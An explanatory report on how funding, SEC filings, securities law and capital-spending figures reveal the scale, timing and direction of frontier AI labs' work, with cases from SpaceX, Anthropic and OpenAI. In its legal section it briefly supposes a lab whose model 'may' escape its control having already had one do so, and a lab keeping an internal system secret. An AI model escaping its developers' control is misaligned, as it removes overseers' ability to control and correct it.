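# How capital markets and investors' rights reveal the progress of AI laboratories

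## How frontier AI is paid for and who is told what

Frontier AI developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet, and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. They need compute, which is the chips and running time used to train models, do research on them and serve them to customers. Compute is expensive, and a developer has to order it years before it knows how much it will need. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said early in 2026 that a company that had bought enough compute for tenfold revenue growth in a year would go bankrupt if revenue grew only fivefold, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

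Developers therefore use other people's money, and the people who supply it want to know what they are paying for. Securities law gives some of them a right to this information, and contracts give it to others. The public often learns it too, because anyone can read a public company's reports and newspapers report on private accounts. This makes the capital markets a source of information about AI progress, though an awkward one, because companies write financial documents for people deciding whether to invest rather than for people following the technology.

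### Where the money comes from

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta can pay for much of their AI work with profits from older businesses such as advertising, software and cloud services (renting computing power to other companies). Their boards of directors see plans and budgets before anyone outside the company and must keep them confidential. Shareholders see the totals later, in quarterly accounts. These companies also look for outside money. In late October 2026, Meta was seeking to raise as much as $95 billion, Hindustan Times reported.

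Younger companies have no such profits, so they sell stakes in themselves to large investors, including venture capital funds, which specialise in young companies, and sovereign funds, which invest a state's money. OpenAI raised $122 billion this way in early 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility* (2026). Other reports give a valuation of $730 billion, which excludes the new money. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). These private investors typically get forecasts and accounts that the public does not. For instance, OpenAI told investors that it expected $105 billion of revenue in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026, a forecast reported in Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência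 para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026).

Some of the outsiders who know most about Anthropic are cloud companies that also compete with it. By October 2026 Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and each had promised much more. Google's further investment depends on performance targets, so Google almost certainly learns whether Anthropic meets them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent computing power to Anthropic, resell its Claude models and offer rival models. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that these partners can see its pricing and commercial terms. All three are public companies with reporting duties of their own.

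Lenders supply a growing share of the funding. Anthropic has a $15 billion credit line from a group of banks and can draw up to $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Larger sums now arrive indirectly. A company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. The first of these deals, called Big Sky, raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion in October, Hindustan Times reported. Lenders mostly care whether the rent will be paid and what the collateral is worth, so they ask about physical things. In June, press reports on what looks like the Big Sky deal gave the size of each layer of debt and the states where the chips would be located (New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana), according to Augment's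 *Anthropic's S-1*.

The last source is the general public. In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time and lists them on a stock exchange. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its IPO and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, not counting the extra shares that the banks running each sale could buy. A regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reads the company's documents first, and then anyone in the world can download them free from its website.

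### Who is public and who is private in December 2026

A public company is one whose shares trade on an exchange, and it must publish regular reports that anyone can read. Shares in a private company change hands only by private arrangement, and the company has to disclose information mainly to people it has agreed to share it with.

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have been public for many years. SpaceX went public on 12 June 2026, at $135 a share, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI to delay IPO until 2027* (2026). SpaceX had absorbed xAI on 2 February, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors who want to see xAI's finances therefore have to separate them from those of SpaceX's rocket and satellite internet businesses. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta present the same difficulty on a larger scale.

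Anthropic, by contrast, works only on AI. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering at $83 a share that The Tech Portal called the largest on record. It will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies, on 21 December, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026). Funds that track the index will then buy the shares automatically, and many of their investors will own part of a frontier lab without having chosen to.

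Buying shares in these companies gives an investor very little control. Elon Musk expected to hold about 82% of the votes at SpaceX after its offering. At Anthropic, the seven co-founders together control a single special share with 50.1% of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. A person with one share of Anthropic cannot change what the company does, but gets the same public filings as the largest fund, because access to those filings doesn't depend on voting power.

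OpenAI remains private. In June it announced that it had confidentially filed for an IPO. It said it might wait because some of what it wanted to do was "likely easier as a private company", but did not say what. By 1 December it was aiming to go public in the first half of 2027 and struggling to complete a private round of up to $20 billion, according to Exame, citing the Financial Times. It also plans to borrow, but has no credit rating from the main agencies. To get one, it would normally have to open its books to the agencies' analysts.

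Some of OpenAI's finances are known even though the company is private. The New York Times obtained figures from its audited accounts, including a net loss of $38.5 billion for 2025. OpenAI's fortunes also affect the share price of SoftBank, a publicly traded Japanese investor that holds a very large stake in the company. SoftBank's shares fell 13% in one day in June on the report that OpenAI might delay its listing, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026).

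### The documents and the terms

Four SEC forms carry most of what public companies disclose.

| Form | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S-1 | The registration statement that a company files before first selling shares to the public; its main part is the prospectus, which describes the business, its accounts and its risks | Anthropic's, filed on 26 October 2026 |
| 10-K | The yearly report, with audited accounts | Anthropic's first, for 2026, due in early 2027 |
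| 10-Q | The shorter report after each of the first three quarters, with unaudited accounts | SpaceX's first, for April to June 2026 |
| 8-K | A report on a particular event, in most cases within four business days | The departure of a chief executive |

The cover of SpaceX's prospectus carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged whether the document is adequate or accurate, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. SEC staff check whether a company has addressed the required subjects, and the company is liable for what it writes.

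A company may also submit a draft S-1 to the SEC confidentially and resolve the staff's objections before publishing it. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a draft, but published none of the contents until its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared nearly five months later. A company that goes ahead with its offering must publish the S-1 and every earlier draft at least 15 days before it starts touring investors to sell the shares, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). These drafts can contain information that the company later removed. SpaceX submitted its first draft on 30 March 2026, and analysts at the data company PitchBook found in an early version that the first two parts of its Colossus II data centre had cost $2.7 million per megawatt of power, a number that SpaceX later took out, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure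 in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. OpenAI's draft is still confidential, and OpenAI would not have to publish it if it dropped its plans for an offering.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. SpaceX's capex was $10.1 billion in the first three months of 2026, including $7.72 billion on AI infrastructure, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*. Capex appears in the accounts of whoever owns the asset, so a lab that rents its chips can use a lot of compute but report little capex.

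Rented compute appears differently in a company's accounts. The notes list purchase commitments, which are contractual duties to pay for goods or services in future years, before the company pays anything. In its amended prospectus of November, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in commitments to buy and lease, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Readers of the October version had calculated totals from $417 billion to roughly $800 billion, probably because some counted leases or older contracts and others did not.

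A contract's cancellation terms can matter as much as its size. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, or about $45 billion in total. But either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic's firm commitment is closer to $4 billion. Anthropic was still a private company at the time, and outsiders know the terms because SpaceX disclosed them in its own prospectus, in a passage highlighted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) on his blog.

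### Scale, direction, timing and capability

Outside observers of AI labs, such as rival companies, foreign governments and worried citizens, may want to know four things, and financial documents are more useful for some of these than for others.

Scale means how much compute, money and staff a developer puts into the work. Financial accounts are most informative about scale because their purpose is to track money. But converting their dollar figures into compute requires assumptions about chip prices and how spending is split between training new models and serving customers.

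Direction means what the developer is trying to build and by what method. Some of it can be inferred from how a company divides its spending, as with SpaceX's AI and rockets. Otherwise, readers have to infer it from what the company writes, and they disagree in their interpretations. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI. This is one close reader's judgement of a document several hundred pages long, much of which he considers boilerplate.

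Timing covers when a training run starts, when a model will be ready and when a data centre opens. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its listing, Anthropic announced that it would postpone pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) of its next model from November to January to meet safety goals. Rivals learned from this that the model would come at least six weeks later than planned. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) lists other possible causes, including rumours of strong November revenue and the stock's entry into the MSCI indices.

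Capability, meaning what the models can do, is the hardest of the four to learn about from financial sources. Revenue is some evidence, since customers pay for models that work, but it only covers models already on sale. A much stronger model that a company uses only internally brings in no revenue of its own, and its cost is included in the company's total spending on compute. In its May 2026 prospectus, for example, SpaceX said that its next model, Grok 5, was "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II". Readers could learn that the model existed, where it was being trained and what stage it had reached, but not how good it was.

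### Secrecy and other people's money

Governments increasingly treat a lead in AI as a matter of national security, and a state that had one might prefer to hide it from its rivals. The sources of money described above make that secrecy harder. Anyone can download Anthropic's prospectus, including a foreign intelligence service. In private rounds, companies disclose information to fewer people, but OpenAI's audited losses still reached the newspapers, and the groups expected to join its latest round include MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. Companies that fund AI from their own profits need to inform the fewest outsiders, but only a handful are profitable enough to do so.

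However, none of these audiences has an obvious right to know what a lab's best model can do, which is what a state would most want to hide. Investors are owed an account of their money, and a lab could conceivably give all of them that while keeping its best system secret. Could a state keep a lead in AI secret while private investors paid for it, or would the information owed to those investors reveal it?

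## What securities law makes a listed AI company disclose

US securities law requires a listed company to disclose specific subjects at set times, and it punishes false or misleading statements. Because no general rule requires companies to announce important news immediately, a company can keep other news secret for a long time, as long as the omission doesn't make its statements misleading.

### When a fact is material

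Most of these duties cover only material facts. The Supreme Court set the test for materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute about a document that shareholders received before voting on the sale of their company. The Court held that a missing fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important when deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The Court rejected the appeals court's looser test, under which a fact was material if a shareholder *might* find it important, because managers afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivial information.

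The test is harder to apply to events that may never happen, and much of what an AI lab knows concerns such events. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a supplier to the steel industry publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, and then merged. Shareholders who had sold too cheaply in the meantime sued. The Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its magnitude, so an unlikely event can be material if it would be big enough.

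Judges weigh an event's probability and magnitude without literally multiplying them, but multiplying them helps show what the test means for AI. Suppose a lab's managers think a training run has a one in ten chance of producing a system that doubles the company's value. The expected gain is a tenth of the company's current value, or nearly $100 billion for a company worth $965 billion, as Anthropic was in its May 2026 funding round. A large capability gain would therefore probably be material well before anyone was sure of it.

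But a company can often keep a material fact secret. The Court in *Basic* took its formula from *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur*, a 1968 federal appeals court decision whose facts are quite close to those of a secret breakthrough. In November 1963 a mining company drilled a test hole in Ontario and found extraordinarily rich ore. It kept the result quiet for months while it bought the surrounding land. The court held that the find was material after a single hole. It accepted the company's silence because secrecy served a legitimate business purpose, but it faulted the insiders who had bought shares before the news came out.

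### Silence, half-truths and the prospectus

Most investors who sue for securities fraud rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general anti-fraud rule. Part (b) prohibits untrue statements of material fact. It also prohibits leaving out a material fact if the omission makes the company's other statements misleading.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a pure omission is not fraud under Rule 10b-5(b), even if another rule required the company to speak. An omission counts only if it creates a half-truth, meaning it makes something the company did say misleading. Macquarie owned terminals that stored products including a high-sulphur fuel oil, which international shipping rules were about to restrict. It did not discuss the restriction in its reports. When it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its shares fell by about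 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that SEC rules had obliged Macquarie to describe the coming restriction as a known trend. After the ruling, the SEC can still punish a company for breaking its disclosure rules, but shareholders cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over silence alone.

AI labs would find it hard to avoid half-truths because they say so much in public, through safety reports, forecasts and long interviews with their chief executives. Even a standard risk warning can expose a company to a lawsuit. In 2018 Google found a security flaw in its social network Google+ and kept it quiet, while its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue, because Alphabet had presented as a possibility something that had already happened. A lab that warned that its models "may" one day escape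 its control, when one already had, would risk a similar lawsuit. The safer course is to refuse consistently to comment on unreleased models, because the Court in *Basic* treated "no comment" as equivalent to silence.

The law is stricter when a company sells shares through a prospectus. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable if its registration statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out a material fact that the rules required. Buyers do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares are liable too, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. This gives everyone involved in an IPO a reason to disclose more than the company would otherwise choose to.

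Section 11 nevertheless does little to protect investors against a company hiding a breakthrough. It applies to the registration statement as of the date the statement took effect, so it does not cover a breakthrough the following month. It also compensates buyers only for losses, and people who bought shares in a company with a secret breakthrough would probably make money when the news came out. They would have a claim if the company had hidden a danger, such as a system its engineers could not control, and the share price fell on the news.

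Companies can also make such suits harder to bring. The Information reported in June that SpaceX's bylaws restrict shareholders' legal actions and send some disputes to arbitration.

### The rules applied to a secret breakthrough

Suppose a listed lab trains a system that can do most of its researchers' work and decides to use it only inside the company. Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of the non-financial information that companies must put in prospectuses and periodic reports, would apply to this system in several ways.

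Item 101 covers the business, including the state of efforts to develop new products where that is material. A lab preparing to sell the system would have to disclose something about it. A purely internal research tool is not clearly a product, so the lab could plausibly leave it out. Item 105 covers the main risks of investing. The lab would have to warn investors about serious dangers the system created, but could do so in fairly general terms and without publishing test results.

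Item 303 comes closest to requiring the lab to disclose its secret. It requires managers to discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect, good or bad, on revenue or income. If the lab expected its new system to produce a much better commercial model within the year, it would struggle to justify saying nothing. But it could write that it expected faster product development and higher revenue without explaining why. If it had no plans to earn money from the system, it might have no trend to report.

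Item 303 also requires a company to disclose its material cash requirements and their general purpose. A lab that wanted to run thousands of copies of its new system would need much more compute, and the cost would appear in this disclosure. But the lab could state the purpose as broadly as "AI infrastructure", and a lab that had made no breakthrough and was buying compute to serve more customers could use the same description.

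Item 601(b)(10) requires a company to attach the text of certain material contracts to its public filings as exhibits. Contracts made in the ordinary course of business are exempt, with four exceptions. The most important exception for AI covers contracts on which the business is "substantially dependent", such as a contract to buy most of the goods or services it needs. A lab that rented most of its compute from one supplier might have to file that contract, and the text could show how many chips it was getting and when. A lab that spread its purchases over several suppliers would have a better argument for filing none of them.

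Form 8-K, which listed companies file to report particular events, has no item for scientific or technical breakthroughs. A company can announce one under a voluntary heading but does not have to. But if hackers stole a new model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the lab would have to report the theft within four business days of concluding that it was material. Outsiders might learn from the report that the lab owned something very valuable, although the lab would not have to describe the model's abilities.

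The rules on personnel cover directors and top executives, so researchers can leave without any filing, even though outsiders often treat departures from a lab as a sign of how its work is going. Four days after SpaceX listed, a shareholder group complained to the SEC that the company's prospectus did not mention the exodus of xAI's co-founders after the merger, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

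Regulation FD, for "fair disclosure", deals with companies that tell some investors more than others. If an executive deliberately gives material information to a fund manager or a stock analyst, the company must publish it at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must publish promptly, usually within 24 hours. So a lab could not show its secret system to a favoured fund and let it trade on what it saw. But the regulation does not apply to disclosures to people who promise to keep the information confidential, and it generally doesn't cover disclosures to customers, suppliers, journalists or government officials acting in those roles. A lab could therefore demonstrate its system to a ministry or a large customer without publishing anything.

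The broadest duty comes from the stock exchange. Nasdaq requires listed companies to promptly disclose any material information that would be expected to affect the value of their shares. On its face, this rule covers a secret breakthrough, but Nasdaq's guidance lets a company wait if it can keep the matter confidential and disclosure would harm its legitimate aims. A lab trying to stay ahead of its rivals would argue that disclosure would do such harm. Nasdaq can halt trading in a company's shares or remove it from the exchange, but shareholders generally can't sue over a broken listing rule.

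### Lawful ways to say less

A company that has to disclose something still has some control over when and how. Before an IPO, it can keep drafts of its registration statement confidential until 15 days before the roadshow, the period when it presents the shares to investors. It may announce that it has submitted a draft, but the rules limit what it can say. Anthropic's notice of June 2026 was two paragraphs long and did not give the number of shares or the price.

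The letters containing the SEC staff's questions and the company's answers stay private for longer, until at least 20 business days after the registration statement takes effect, so people buying shares in the IPO can read the drafts but not the letters. Usvyatsky and McKenna (2026), in *Post-mortem*, tested how much an investor could work out without them. In May they compared SpaceX's confidential draft with its public prospectus and guessed from the changes what the staff had asked about. When the letters came out on 13 July, a month after the IPO, many of their guesses proved right.

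The method failed where SpaceX talked the staff out of a change, since that left no trace in the prospectus. The staff's first letter contained 56 comments, against an average of 22 in a recent sample of IPOs. SpaceX avoided one change by persuading the staff that its whole AI business was a single segment for reporting purposes, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's Review of SpaceX*. Investors therefore don't get separate profit figures for building the Grok models and for renting compute to other labs. The accounting rules base segments on how a company's managers view the business, which gives the company considerable influence over the result.

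Since 2019, a company has been able to redact terms from contracts it has to file without asking the SEC first, provided the terms are not material and the company treats them as confidential. SEC staff may ask to see the full text and may challenge the redactions. In a compute contract, a company would probably redact prices, chip quantities and delivery dates, which are also what a rival would most like to know. But it would have trouble arguing that the price of its largest contract was immaterial, so companies can more easily use the rule to withhold technical details than large sums.

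Under US accounting standards, a company must report when one customer accounts for 10% or more of its revenue, and how much revenue that is, but it doesn't have to name the customer. Regulation S-K required the name in some cases until 2020, when the SEC replaced that requirement with a more general one.

Very large companies have a further advantage, because materiality depends on the size of the company disclosing. A contract that would transform a small supplier may be minor for Alphabet or Amazon. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis of company filings by Cape Fear Advisors, pointed out that Anthropic's two largest compute deals, with Google and Amazon, appeared in those suppliers' filings only as part of larger totals. Smaller suppliers had described their deals with Anthropic by name.

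### The plan for half-yearly reports

The SEC may soon let companies report less often. US companies have had to file quarterly reports on Form 10-Q since 1970, according to Cadwalader's *Revisiting Public Disclosure Frequency* (2025). On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed to let them file one half-yearly report instead, on a new Form 10-S with the same kinds of information as a 10-Q. National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) explained that a company would choose once a year by ticking a box on its annual report and could not switch back before the year was over.

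Large companies would have 40 days to file the new report, the same as now. Information about compute purchases in January would therefore reach the public by about 9 August, rather than 10 May. Purchases in July would first appear in the annual report early the next year, mixed in with everything else from the previous twelve months. Outsiders would see a sudden increase in a lab's spending later and less clearly.

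The proposal is unpopular with investors, most of whom preferred quarterly reports in a survey reported by Cohn (2026) in *Investors oppose semiannual reporting, says poll*. More than 200,000 people sent comments to the SEC, and 99% of the comments opposed the plan, according to Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026). The group campaigns against the proposal and encouraged people to comment, so its count is a poor guide to public opinion. The proposal was not yet a final rule in August, when the group said that the SEC still intended to go ahead.

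Even if the SEC adopts the rule, the large AI companies may not use it. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting*, an analysis by lawyers, predicted that most large and medium-sized companies would keep reporting quarterly because investors expect it and loan agreements often require quarterly figures. It also warned that fewer reports could increase the risk of insider trading and Regulation FD violations. Nasdaq would have to change its own rule requiring quarterly information before SpaceX or Anthropic could take full advantage of the option.

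### Why SpaceX did not file its Anthropic contracts

SpaceX's agreements to rent compute to Anthropic show how these rules work. The companies signed them on 3 May 2026, while the SEC was reviewing SpaceX's draft prospectus. Anthropic announced the arrangement three days later without giving a price. SpaceX disclosed the price and a 90-day exit clause in its public prospectus on 20 May.

On 28 May Elon Musk wrote on X that the deal was really a 180-day lease, with 90 days' notice after that, and that SpaceX had wanted the short term. The Information argued that the prospectus should have included such details from the start. SpaceX later added an initial three-month period before either side could give notice. Together with the 90 days' notice, that comes to roughly the 180 days Musk described.

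The SEC staff wrote to SpaceX the day after Musk's post. They noted the $1.25 billion monthly price and added, "Please tell us what consideration you gave to filing this agreement." *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, quotes this part of the letter in full. The staff described the price as one of the revisions SpaceX made in response to an earlier comment, which suggests that the staff helped prompt the disclosure. National Law Review was more cautious, noting that SpaceX might have added the information anyway because the deal was new.

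SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June, and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the main passages. SpaceX said that the agreements were ordinary-course contracts and that none of the four exceptions applied. It gave two reasons for saying that its business was not substantially dependent on the agreements. First, compute was so scarce that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for SpaceX's own models. Second, either side could leave on 90 days' notice without penalty, which SpaceX called "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement". Eleven days later, SpaceX went public without filing the contracts.

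The first reason was good. On 5 June, four days after the letter, Google agreed to rent about 110,000 of SpaceX's chips, so SpaceX clearly had other buyers. The claim that the contracts were ordinary is more doubtful, since SpaceX had only just begun signing deals of this size and kind.

The law allows SpaceX to treat the contracts as central when selling shares and as ordinary when deciding what to file, although Cape Fear Advisors objected that it could not. The exhibit rule concerns whether the business could manage without a contract. Even if it could, the contract can be important enough that investors must know its main terms.

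The classification also affected disclosure after the IPO, because the Form 8-K rule on new and amended contracts uses the same ordinary-course test as the exhibit rule. In July, Cape Fear Advisors expected SpaceX to have to file an 8-K if it materially changed the Anthropic deal. By October the companies had changed it a great deal. The full monthly price had risen to about two and a half times the June figure, and neither side could give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. SpaceX had filed ten 8-Ks since its prospectus, but only one under the heading for material contracts, about its purchase of the software company Cursor.

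SpaceX had been much more forthcoming during the IPO. It disclosed the Google contract on the day it was signed, in a prospectus supplement that gave the price, the number of chips and the delivery deadline. SpaceX was then seeking $75 billion from public investors, and omitting the contract could have exposed the company and its banks to lawsuits.

After the IPO, SpaceX's quarterly reports did not name Anthropic but referred to a "Customer B", which supplied 19.5% of revenue in the second quarter and 34.5% in the third. Bloomberg reported on 29 October that Customer B was Anthropic. Anthropic's prospectus had disclosed the new terms three days earlier. If Anthropic's plans to go public had still been confidential, readers of SpaceX's filings would have seen that an unnamed customer was paying much more, but not that the exit dates had moved.

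## Estimating computing power from capital spending

A listed company can redact its contracts and leave its customers unnamed, but it must report every quarter how much it spent on long-lived assets. At Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, most of this spending now goes into data centres and the machines inside them. An analyst can use the figure to estimate how many AI chips a company buys and how large a model those chips could train. These estimates give a fair idea of the scale of a company's computing, but they are a poor guide to any particular model.

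### From dollars to operations

The estimate takes two steps. The first converts money into chips:

> Chips bought = capex × share spent on AI servers ÷ full cost per chip

The full cost covers the chip and its share of the server, memory and networking around it. The second step converts chips into training compute, which analysts measure in arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers:

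> Training compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. Chips fall short largely because they wait for data from memory and from each other.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion, puts 60% of it into AI servers and pays $40,000 per chip, which gets it 150,000 chips. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ (a million billion) operations per second, a training run that uses all of them at 40% utilisation for 90 days takes about 4.7 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about 12 times the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations that Meta reported for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024.

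Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43% for the same Llama model, so assuming 40% is reasonable. The assumed speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second is about right for Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, but newer chips are more than twice as fast. The table changes one input at a time, using illustrative ranges.

| Input | Example | Range | Training compute (10²⁶ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share spent on AI servers | 60% | 50% to 75% | 3.9 to 5.8 |
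| Full cost per chip | $40,000 | $60,000 to $30,000 | 3.1 to 6.2 |
| Operations per second | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 4.7 to 11.7 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30% to 50% | 3.5 to 5.8 |
| Length of the run | 90 days | 60 to 120 days | 3.1 to 6.2 |

The estimate ranges from 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, with all five inputs at the low end, to 3.2 × 10²⁷, about 25 times as much, with all five at the high end. The real error is probably smaller, because some mistakes cancel out. For instance, expensive chips tend to be fast. Assuming a chip that costs $60,000 and does 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second gives 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations, less than twice the original estimate.

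The example also assumes that all 150,000 chips work on a single training run. If only a tenth of them do, the run uses 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the number used to train the Llama model of 2024. Companies rarely say how many of their chips work on one model, so this assumption can affect the estimate more than any of the inputs in the table.

### What the largest spenders report

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had about $210 billion in capital spending from July to September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

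| Company | Capex, July to September 2026 | Forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |

The companies have said less about 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase, but neither gave a number. Meta (2026) said it was still working on its budget and would keep "investing aggressively". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. Bank of America estimates as much as $1.163 trillion for the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

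This spending has begun to exceed the cash from the companies' older businesses. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) reported that Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares in those three months. Even the labs best able to pay for AI from their own profits now answer to more outside investors.

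An analyst has to check what these numbers include before using them. Microsoft's $45.2 billion, up 30% from a year earlier, includes finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Without those leases, Microsoft spent $39.4 billion in cash, up 103%, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026). Someone who compared Microsoft's cash figure with another company's total would badly misjudge how fast Microsoft's spending was growing. Definitions matter less for Amazon, whose third-quarter capex was $75.9 billion according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese report on its call with investors. That is about 4% below Fitzgerald's figure.

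### What the money buys

The companies disclose some information about how they divide their spending, which analysts can use instead of the 60% assumption. In July, Alphabet planned to spend around 60% on servers and the rest on data centres and networking equipment, according to S&P Global (2026). In October, it said that 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure had gone to servers and networking, and 35% to data centres. The share for servers alone may not have risen, because Alphabet had moved networking into the same group as servers. An analyst who uses the 65% figure also has to include networking in the cost per chip.

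Microsoft reports the share of its capital spending that goes to short-lived assets, mainly processors. According to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社, this share was about 75% in the third quarter, up from about 66% in the previous three quarters and about 50% a year earlier. If those shares are right, Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets rose from about $17 billion to $34 billion in a year. Its total capital spending grew by only 30%, so the total alone would not have shown that spending on these assets nearly doubled.

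Some of the increase came from higher prices. Microsoft's finance chief said spending on short-lived assets included higher memory and storage costs (陆, *微软最新财报出炉*, 2026). Amazon raised its 2026 spending forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion because of a shortage of memory chips (Asianet Newsable, *AMZN Stock Drops 7% As AI Spending Soars Past Expectations*, 2026). A rival that assumed the extra $20 billion would buy half a million more AI chips at $40,000 each could be entirely wrong.

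Amazon's total also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), so Fitzgerald's figure of $51.1 billion for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is a better starting point and allows a rough test of the first formula. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. That comes to about 570,000 chips a quarter, or 2.25 million a year.

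If 60% of capital spending goes to AI servers and each chip costs $40,000, the formula gives about 770,000 chips for the quarter, around a third more than Jassy's figure. To match his figure, each chip would have to cost about $54,000. This is surprisingly high, because Amazon designs some of its own AI chips and should get them for less than Nvidia charges. AWS probably spends a good deal on ordinary servers and on chips it has not yet installed. Still, an error of a third is small for an outsider's estimate.

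### Customers, research and delays

Cloud companies buy chips for their customers as well as for their own research. *FY27 Q1* reports that at the end of September, customers had contracts to pay Microsoft a further $677 billion for its commercial products and services. AWS had $578 billion of such orders, and its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic. A chip in Amazon's accounts may therefore be training one of Anthropic's models, and adding Amazon's chips to the compute that Anthropic has agreed to rent counts some of them twice. A lab also has to divide the compute it rents between research and serving its own users.

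This problem is smaller for Meta, since most of its revenue comes from advertising. But Meta said in October that it could move capacity between model training, its core business and new products. Its accounts therefore show how much it could spend on a training run, but not how much it does.

Alphabet puts frontier AI development first when allocating its custom chips, ahead of products such as Search, YouTube and its cloud service, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese summary of its July call with investors. Alphabet also reported a third-quarter operating loss of $7.66 billion on "Alphabet-level activities", which it said mainly reflected AI research and development, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). An analyst cannot put this loss into the formula as if it were capex, because research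 expenses usually include salaries and accountants spread the cost of a server over its useful life, which is about six years at Alphabet.

Timing causes further errors. Microsoft told investors to expect capex of $50 billion in the third quarter but spent $45.2 billion. Its head of investor relations said that suppliers had delivered some capacity late and that the company's plans had not changed, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. An outsider who saw only the lower figure might have concluded that Microsoft was cutting back.

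A company trains on chips it bought over several years. To estimate the computing power it can use today, an analyst has to add up those purchases, then subtract the chips the company has retired and those still waiting for power or a finished building. Part of the latest quarter's capital spending pays for buildings that will hold chips the company hasn't bought yet.

### Leases and off-balance-sheet data centres

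Whether a rented data centre counts towards capex depends on the lease. Payments under an ordinary operating lease are running costs, not capex. For a finance lease, Microsoft includes the whole value in its capex when the lease starts, while Meta includes the repayments as it makes them.

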